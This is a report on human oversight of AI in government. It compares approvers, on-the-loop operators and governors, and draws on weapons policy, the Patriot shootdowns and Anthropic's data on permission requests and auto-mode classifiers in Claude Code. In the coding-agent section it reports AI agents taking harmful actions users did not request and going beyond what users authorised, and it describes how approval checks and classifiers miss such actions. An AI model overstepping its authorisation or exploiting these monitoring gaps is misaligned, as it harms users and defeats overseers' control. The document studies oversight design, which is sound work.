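# Human oversight of AI in government: from on-the-loop operator to governor

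## Three human roles: approver, on-the-loop operator and governor

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is how people direct, check and correct systems that make decisions or take actions. Governments have used software for decades to calculate tax bills and sort applications, usually with an official who approves the result or handles the cases the software cannot. That arrangement is harder to maintain with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions toward a goal. An agent can look up a record, write to a claimant and issue a payment, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an essay by a working group of government officials, describes "a person setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step".

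One response is to change the responsible official's job from operator to governor. An operator watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. A governor decides in advance what the system may do, chooses which cases reach a person, checks results in bulk, and changes or withdraws the system's authority if the results are bad. Whether a government should make this change depends on which problems people in each role can catch and what their work costs.

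This section compares the three roles using a hypothetical benefits agency that decides 100,000 claims a month with an AI system. The system gets 2% of them wrong, or 2,000 claims a month. As a result, some people don't receive money they are legally owed, and others receive money they may have to pay back. A human review of one claim takes 10 minutes and costs 6 euros.

An approver, or "human in the loop", must agree to each decision before it takes effect. The approver sees one claim and the system's proposed decision, acts before any money moves, and can change only that claim. Requiring approval for every decision would take about 16,700 staff hours and cost the agency 600,000 euros a month. Even if staff caught every error, the agency would spend 300 euros for each wrong decision prevented.

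An on-the-loop operator watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop or change its actions. Decisions take effect unless the operator objects. The agency's monthly claims, spread over 160 working hours, come to 625 an hour, or roughly one every six seconds, so about a hundred others go through while the operator reviews one properly. An operator who spent the whole month reviewing randomly chosen claims would get through 960 and find about 19 of the 2,000 errors. Lapses of attention, which become more likely as volume grows, would reduce that number. Operators therefore need an alarm or a filter to flag problems, and can do little about errors that look like ordinary decisions.

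"Governor" has no agreed definition in the literature on AI. This report uses it to mean a person or body that sets a system's objectives and limits, decides which cases the system must send to people, checks overall results, can change or withdraw the system's authority, and answers for the outcome. The governor puts the limits into a mandate, a written and technically enforced statement of what the system may do, may not do and must refer to a person. Escalation means sending a case to a person before a decision on it takes effect.

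Suppose that 500 of the agency's 2,000 errors come from a single misreading of the rule on part-time earnings. Approvers would correct the same mistake 500 times a month. A governor who spots the pattern can have the instruction fixed once, or send every claim involving part-time earnings to staff until the fix is ready. But a governor's own mistakes do more harm, because a badly written rule affects every claim it covers and no one checks each claim. A single wrongful refusal is also hard to notice in the governor's monthly figures, where it amounts to a thousandth of a percentage point.

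| Role | What the person sees | When the person can act | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | One case and the proposed decision | Before the decision takes effect | That case |
| On-the-loop operator | A running system: live decisions and alarms | While the system runs | The current action, or whether the system keeps running |
| Governor | Totals, samples, complaints, patterns in escalated cases | Before the system starts and at every later review | The rules for all cases, and the system's authority to act |

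The roles can coexist in one agency. Approvers still handle escalated claims, and the governor decides which claims need an approver.

### Where the loop terms come from

Engineers had long spoken of a human in a control loop, but the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop spread through the debate over autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* classified robotic weapons by the human's part in an attack. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input.

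The US Department of Defense issued its own rules the same month, in Directive 3000.09, dated 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's guidelines aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the department's own category names to the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected (in the loop). A supervised autonomous weapon has an operator who can monitor and halt it (on the loop). An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention (out of the loop). US policy does not prohibit this last category.

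The department requires weapons in every category to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is looser than it may sound. As the Congressional Research Service explains, humans must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. This role is already different from that of an operator who is ready to press a stop button.

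Much of the rest of the directive reads, in today's terms, like a list of a governor's duties, none of which involves watching a weapon in flight. Senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development and again before fielding. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions, it must break off or obtain more operator input, which is a form of escalation. If the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.

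The department updated the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called that a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. US officials defend the vagueness. A 2018 government white paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, settings and even functions of a single weapon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due in early September, but by early December there was no public report of a new text.

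The labels also depend as much on procedure as on machinery. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril marketed it with an "operator on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, a person still had to make the final decision on each target, which made that person an approver. The benefits agency could likewise run the same software with a person approving each claim or with nobody reviewing any of them.

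### Near-equivalents of "governor"

Civilian policy adopted the loop terms, and in 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI added a third, "human-in-command", in its ethics guidelines. A human in command can oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it. The group also broadened "on the loop" to cover intervention during a system's design as well as monitoring of its operation, so European and American officials may use the phrase for different jobs.

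"Human-in-command" comes close to "governor", but its meaning shifts in practice. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns the term to the level of governance, where people keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives. Yet its worked example is a researcher in a clinical trial who reviews an AI system's safety predictions and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations, which is an approver's role. The definition also falls short for this report because it is mainly about authority, and an official can hold full authority over a system without ever measuring what it does.

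The meaning of "human over the loop" varies even more. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, in its 2020 edition, uses the phrase for someone who monitors a system and can take over if something unexpected happens, which describes an on-the-loop operator. Other writers on AI agents use it for someone who sets policy from above the process. "Governor" appears occasionally, for example in a section title of Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Their framework centres on a "governance control plane", an architecture that allocates authority to AI systems, enforces limits and keeps records, and they describe their terms as a working vocabulary, "not an established taxonomy".

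*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a firmer distinction, between control and oversight. Control is operational and happens before or during a system's operation. Oversight is part of management and governance, or happens after the fact, or both. Most of a governor's work is oversight in this sense, but so is some of the on-the-loop operator's, because the paper counts real-time human monitoring as "active oversight". The paper adds that oversight can prevent failures only if it leads to some form of control, a condition that matters a great deal for a governor. If the head of the benefits agency learns about the part-time earnings error but has no technical means of changing the instruction or diverting those claims, knowing about the error won't prevent it from recurring.

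Manheim and Homewood also show why it is better to define the roles by what people can see and do than by their position relative to a loop. If human inspectors work at the end of an automated production line, managers can describe the arrangement as an automated process with separate human oversight, or as one larger system with humans in the loop. The inspectors do the same work either way. A related weakness of loop language is that it implies a single cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with a person inside or outside it. The agency runs 100,000 such cycles a month, and its governor is neither inside nor outside any one of them.

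### The engineering governor

In engineering, a governor is a device that compares a machine's output with a set point, the value its operators want, and corrects the difference. The classic case is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late 1780s. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As it speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve a little; as it slows, they drop and the valve opens. In the simplest form of the arrangement, with set point *r*, measured output *y* and a constant *K* for the strength of the response, the correction is

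*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*).

If the agency's target error rate is 1% and the measured rate is 2%, the governor responds by sending more claims to staff or narrowing what the system may decide alone.

The comparison with an engine governor shows some requirements that the political sense of "governor" hides. A governor needs a measurement, but a benefits system has no equivalent of the spinning arms, so nobody knows that its error rate is 2% until people have re-examined some decisions. Delay also matters, because an agency that audits monthly corrects this month's claims using last month's evidence. An engine whose governor reacts late and strongly can swing between too fast and too slow, a problem that James Clerk Maxwell analysed in 1868. A simple proportional governor also tends to leave some error. A heavily loaded engine needs a wider valve opening, but the arms open the valve wider only when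 the engine slows and they drop, so the engine settles slightly below the speed its owner wanted.

Manheim and Homewood cite a classical result from control theory that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They conclude that designers cannot build adequate limits where the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded. A benefits system with a fixed list of decisions therefore suits a governor far better than a general-purpose agent with open access to a ministry's files.

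The analogy also leaves out the mill owner, who chose the speed that Watt's device maintained, could shut the engine down and had to answer for it if someone got hurt. The human governor takes on the owner's role as well as the device's. The White House memorandum of June 2026 describes something close to the device's role when it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Under a separate heading, it leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use.

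### Five user roles for AI agents

The loop terms describe weapons and decision systems better than they describe software agents that work through a long task with someone nearby. For these agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale based on the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice, the paper takes one agent, with a fixed model and tools, through the same request at every level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

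At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans and does the work while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page or completes some code. A collaborator shares the work, edits the agent's plan and can take over its tasks at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences to an agent that does the planning and most of the work. The consultant can pause the agent but may not be able to take over directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

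This scale uses some of these terms differently from the usage above. Its operator directs the work from moment to moment, whereas an on-the-loop operator watches a system that runs on its own. The closest match to the on-the-loop operator is the observer, who can shut everything down but cannot correct individual actions. "Approver" is also narrower here, because the agent seeks permission only for actions it classes as consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question how an agent can reliably identify those actions.

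The paper also gives a reason not to put much weight on the line between approver and observer. In a hypothetical safety test, an agent at the observer level earns money on its own, while one at the approver level fails because it stops to ask for approval. A company's safety framework might rate the second agent as safer. But if that agent lacks only a click of approval, the two pose similar risks, because an approver adds safety only if they might refuse.

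The scale has no level for a governor because each level describes how a user deals with an agent on a request that the user has made. A governor acts on many runs at once, most of them on behalf of people the governor will never meet, and may have made none of the requests. The governor's decisions set the level for each type of claim, and the same governor could place one type at the approver level and another at the observer level.

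In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the closest counterpart to a governor is a third-party governing body outside the scale of autonomy levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that this body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers of agents. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it if any of those changed. The body would test the agent privately before issuing a certificate. It would do part of a governor's job by setting limits, but it would not choose the agent's objectives, monitor its results in use or answer to a claimant whose claim was wrongly refused.

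### An older precedent in public administration

Governments had moved judgment away from individual cases well before AI agents. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in an article on what they called street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracies, drawing on the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. They focused on discretion, an official's freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular person.

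In a street-level bureaucracy, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, the official who deals with the citizen has discretion. A caseworker hears the applicant's circumstances and judges whether they fit the rule. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the caseworker still handles the file but answers a fixed series of questions in a program that produces most of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, caseworkers no longer handle routine cases. The remaining staff design and maintain the system, help citizens use it, or manage the process.

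Bovens and Zouridis's central point was that discretion had moved from the official who decides a single case to the designer who turns the statute into software. If a statute reduces grants for students who live with their parents, somebody must decide whether that includes a student who goes home every weekend. In an automated agency, the designer decides this once, for everyone, and may regard it as a technical detail. Legal safeguards had been developed for the official and applied poorly to the designer.

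That is an earlier form of the governor's position, with the same trade-off between consistency and attention to the individual. The designers of 2002 had the advantage of writing explicit rules, so an auditor could in principle read the program and find the line that produced a wrong decision. An AI system that has learned from examples can misapply the part-time earnings rule without any line of code containing the error, so its governor has to look for such errors in its decisions.

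## Why watching each action becomes less reliable as volume and autonomy grow

After leave, training and other duties, a full-time reviewer at the benefits agency has perhaps 120 hours a month for reviews, enough for 720 claims at 10 minutes each. Reviewing every claim would take 16,700 hours a month, so the agency would need about 139 reviewers, and twice as many if the number of claims doubled.

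The work also grows with the system's autonomy. Suppose the agency replaces a system that only proposes decisions with an agent that looks up a tax record, asks an employer to confirm wages, writes to the claimant and issues the payment. If officials must approve each of these four actions, the same 139 reviewers receive 400,000 requests a month and have two and a half minutes for each.

Large benefits agencies employ thousands of people, so a government could pay for 139 reviewers if they caught most of the 2,000 errors. But there are good reasons to doubt that they would catch that many, and an on-the-loop operator is even less likely to.

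### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it in 2003 as one way to measure how much of a user's attention a robot demands. The usual formula needs two quantities. Unattended time, or "neglect time", is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Attention time, or "interaction time", is how long a person needs to put it back on course. Then

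systems per person = unattended time / attention time + 1.

If a system can run alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one operator can supervise 45/5 + 1 = 10 systems. While the first system runs alone, the operator has time to give each of the other nine its 5 minutes.

The formula gives a best case. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that it assumes requests for help arrive one at a time and get an instant response. It also assumes that the operator always attends to the right system and never sits idle while one needs attention. Ten systems that each need help for 5 minutes in every 50 would take up all of the operator's time, so the schedule works only if they take turns perfectly. In practice, two will need help at once, and one will have to wait because people can solve only one complex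 problem at a time.

In a standard queueing calculation, if running times and attention times vary at random (exponentially, with averages of 45 and 5 minutes), each of the ten systems waits about 10 minutes for help on average. The operator is still idle for a sixth of the time, because spare time in quiet spells can't be used to handle requests that arrive later.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding waiting time to attention time:

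systems per person = unattended time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1.

With six systems, the average wait in the queue falls to just under 4 minutes, and the corrected formula gives 45/(5 + 4) + 1 = 6. So queues alone reduce the operator's capacity from ten systems to about six.

A second kind of waiting happens when a system needs help and the operator hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell studied both kinds in a simulation where one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator monitored them and changed their plans when something unexpected happened. Waiting cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators failing to notice a problem. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions, which should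 nearly eliminate queues, the prediction fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell treat their corrected figures as upper limits. They also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Attention time isn't fixed either. *Fan-out*, a 2004 study by Olsen and Wood using simulated search robots, divided it into four parts: checking all the robots to choose one, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. Checking takes longer with every robot added, and remembering takes longer as the robots get into more varied situations. Olsen and Wood also found that they had overestimated unattended time because they had measured how long a robot could keep going by itself. In practice, users redirected robots before they reached an obstacle, or gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them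 with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) accounts for this with a new formula that separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its supervisor believes it can. The two most common older formulas also gave numbers that were too high in that study.

All of these formulas suit machines that visibly stop or drift off course. When the benefits system misapplies the rule on part-time earnings, it keeps deciding 625 claims an hour with no visible sign of error. The "wait" for attention lasts until somebody notices the mistake, which could take months.

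### Vigilance, awareness and automation bias

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why noticing problems is so difficult. She started by observing that designers automate a process because they consider its operator unreliable, and then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

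Watching is the first part of oversight to fail. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which showed that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

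A reviewer at the benefits agency has more to do than someone watching a dial, but with 2% of decisions wrong, the reviewer still meets only about one error in every eight hours of review. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.2%, the gap between errors grows to more than 80 hours, or most of a month's reviewing. Claimants are much better off with the improved system, but the reviewer's job is harder because errors are so rare.

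When an alarm goes off, the operator needs to know what the system has been doing. Researchers call this situation awareness, which involves perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel and must act on minimal information. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a fault, so that the readings look normal until the fault is too big to control.

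Even an alert and well-informed person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is partly reasonable, since the reviewer knows that the system is right 98 times in 100. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem, writing that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If an organisation installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The monitor can at most judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable overall, and when the two disagree, it isn't clear whose judgment should win.

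Her remedies depended on how quickly the process could go wrong. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. When a person has to check the details, the computer must make decisions using methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. A government that wants officials to check each automated decision will often have to give up some of the speed it bought the system for.

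### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes the incidents in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot launches a missile only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic mode therefore turns the crew from approvers into on-the-loop operators. The Army had come to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to take part in each step.

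The first incident was on 22 March, when a Patriot battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and engaged it under the rules for self-defence, according to Hansard (2004), the record of the UK Parliament. The minister said that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed, and Patriot's criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too wide. The UK Ministry of Defence also listed firing doctrine, crew training and "autonomous" operation of the battery as contributing factors. "Autonomous" seems to have meant that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, since FlightGlobal connected the term with the battery's communications equipment. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado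 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

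The officer was in command and had a working means of control, but he lacked an accurate picture of the system's state. Bainbridge had described this gap in awareness twenty years earlier. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, summed up the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so there were millions of occasions when a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft, and even a very rare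 misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. The two shootings were 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements but only about 0.005% of the sorties. A crew member could have watched friendly aircraft for weeks without having a reason to doubt the software.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, names automation bias as a factor but warns against blaming the operators too much. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the people who wrote the training and procedures didn't hear about it. Instead, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". According to a July 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had also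 lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

Hawley had warned of such accidents in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. The Defense Science Board's account is compatible with his, although it puts the poor performance of the friend-or-foe equipment first and the weak data links between air defence systems second. More attentive crews would not have fixed either problem.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. Hawley agreed that soldiers should make the final decisions, but he came to doubt that training alone could make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, acted as a governor and immediately withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. There was often too little time to get approval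 before a ballistic missile arrived, so Hawley thought the order took Patriot out of combat, but luckily no more missiles came.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

The Patriot evidence comes from only two accidents, each with several causes. Software development offers far more data on people approving an AI agent's actions, though most of it comes from a company that sells the agent. Claude Code, made by the US company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

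Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a newer figure, with users approving 97% of permission requests. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39%. Anthropic also announced that a classifier, a separate AI check on each action, would replace the permission requests by default for most individual and small-team users.

The contrast between how people review commands and how they review plans suggests that they use their judgment more when requests are few and concern something they have a view on. This gives some support to having officials spend their time on the benefits system's instructions and limits instead of on individual claims. But the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Programmers may also reject a plan because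 they want the work done differently, not because they caught a danger.

Many users had already stopped approving every step on their own. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If a ministry requires a click for every action, its staff may do the same without any accountable person having decided that they should.

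Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by paying 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

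The published totals make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

A person and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the result carried over to the benefits agency, having a tired approver review actions after a good automated check would add almost nothing.

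The result might not carry over fully. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% might reflect differences between people, if those who clicked through fastest were also the ones who reached 50 requests. The study doesn't report how often people refused harmless commands, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier was also doing the job its designers built it for. Deleting a production database is recognisably dangerous, whereas a wrongly refused benefit claim looks much like a correctly refused one.

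A programmer may also spend a few seconds on a permission request, while the agency's reviewers have ten minutes and know benefits law. Trials with officials and judges are therefore a better guide to how well the reviewers would do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, though this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded harm on a 10-point scale, and "serious" meant at least 7, for example deleting rows from a production database. The percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data, so they are not rates of harm for all sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the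 two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic has a stake in these results. Auto mode lets its agent run for longer, and in the same announcement the company reports that business users who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. But Anthropic also reported, in an earlier post, that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It conceded there that the switch was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. In the August announcement, it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

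The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in the earlier tests. A filter with that error rate would hold up about 400 of the agency's correct decisions each month. Staff could manage that many if they reviewed them promptly, but leaving them unreviewed would be a serious problem.

### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops.

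Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not necessarily a loss of oversight. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from approver to on-the-loop operator as they gain experience.

The data are consistent with that, but they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which improves the work but may have nothing to do with preventing harm. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more intervention however closely they watched. At an interruption rate of 9%, 91% of turns still run until the agent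 stops by itself. To find out whether users are overseeing the agent better or just less, someone would have to plant errors in long automatic runs and count how many the users caught.

The August experiment suggests that these users lost little when they stopped approving individual commands, if they had been catching only about one dangerous command in seven. It is less certain what they gained. Programmers can practically check results instead of steps because they can run the finished code and see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that in law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it. A benefits decision has no equivalent of a failed software test, and the claimant knows the most about the case.

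Claude Code also did some of the supervising by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to request approval for an action. This could mean an operator no longer has to spot every difficult moment, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure. A system that had confidently misread the part-time earnings rule would not stop to ask, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

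The study also suggests that people are less involved in the hardest tasks. When agents worked through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

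Anthropic advises policymakers not to require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggests asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor effectively and intervene. The advice against requiring approval for every action fits the evidence well. But the Patriot officer was in a position to intervene, in that he had the authority and a working communication link, so a regulator would need a stricter test.

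### Redesigning agents around their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept most of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. They argue that people fail at oversight because developers have built agents that make it nearly impossible, and that the agents and the organisations using them should be redesigned so that overseers can think. They oppose having overseers step back, because agents can take damaging or irreversible actions that no one will catch by looking only at the final output. Testing in advance can't cover every sequence of actions, because agents are designed to be flexible, so someone has to assess what an agent does while it is running.

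The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must follow a long and fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations while trying to do their own work. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they get less practice at the critical judgment oversight requires. The paper notes that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. But an agent can depart from a plan its user has read carefully, which makes it less reassuring that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans.

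Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use human approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. This can happen without anyone intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk and does not measure it in a deployed agent.

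Some of the proposed remedies make the person think before accepting an answer. A reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or have to verify something specific before a consequential action goes ahead. Others save the reviewer's attention by letting agents act freely within set bounds, grouping related actions into one batch, and leaving routine checks to software. Employers would add breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, and ensure that overseers gain nothing by approving. They could also test overseers with "canaries", known errors planted in the agent's work, and watch for warning signs such as review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. The paper acknowledges that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

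The paper also answers several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user must authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They point out that users rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers one, even when the explanation is wrong. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. But if developers align systems using human ratings, tired overseers may be supplying those ratings.

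This position paper does not test its package of remedies on people supervising agents, and some of its evidence about damage to thinking comes from quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Its diagnosis still fits Anthropic's experiment well, particularly the decline over a session, which breaks and rotation might reduce. But people caught only 17% early on, when they were fresh, which suggests that rest alone would not be enough.

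The staff time required limits how far a government could apply these ideas. If reviewers at the benefits agency recorded their own decision on every claim before seeing the system's, they would be doing all the work themselves. The agency would still need its 139 reviewers, and the system would save little. For a few hundred difficult claims a month, the same procedure is feasible and probably worthwhile. Somebody has to choose those claims, set the bounds within which the agent may act freely, and decide how many errors to plant. These are a governor's decisions, so the paper's proposals depend on having a governor, even though the paper argues for keeping people engaged while the agent runs.

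The feedback loop is also a danger for the governor. Suppose the agency's monthly report shows that staff approved 97% of the system's proposed decisions. If 2% of the decisions were wrong, the approval rate would be close to 97% whether staff reviewed them carefully or had stopped reading. If the agency had planted 100 errors among the month's claims and staff had caught 14, the governor would know that staff were not reviewing carefully.

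## Setting what the system may do: objectives, permissions and limits

The governor's first task is to write the mandate. People tend to scrutinise a plan more closely than a stream of single actions, and an official can justify spending days on a document that will govern 100,000 decisions a month.

### The parts of a mandate

A mandate starts with the objective and how the agency will measure it. The benefits agency wants to pay people what the law entitles them to, on time. If it judges the system by money saved, every wrongful refusal of a 600-euro claim improves the score by 600 euros. If it judges by speed, the system can score well by granting every claim. Accuracy is a better measure, but a single accuracy figure counts a five-euro miscalculation and the loss of a family's whole income as one error each. The agency therefore needs separate figures for wrongful refusals and wrongful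 payments, including the sums involved. It can get them from a sample audit, in which staff fully re-examine a selected share of decisions.

The choice of measure matters more as systems get more discretion. In *The Agentic State*, a white paper on how AI agents might remake government, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) foresee back-office agents that "decide along KPI [key performance indicator] targets" and escalate only unusual cases. If a target is bad, an agent may pursue it through thousands of cases before anyone checks, whereas a caseworker may notice the absurd results and complain.

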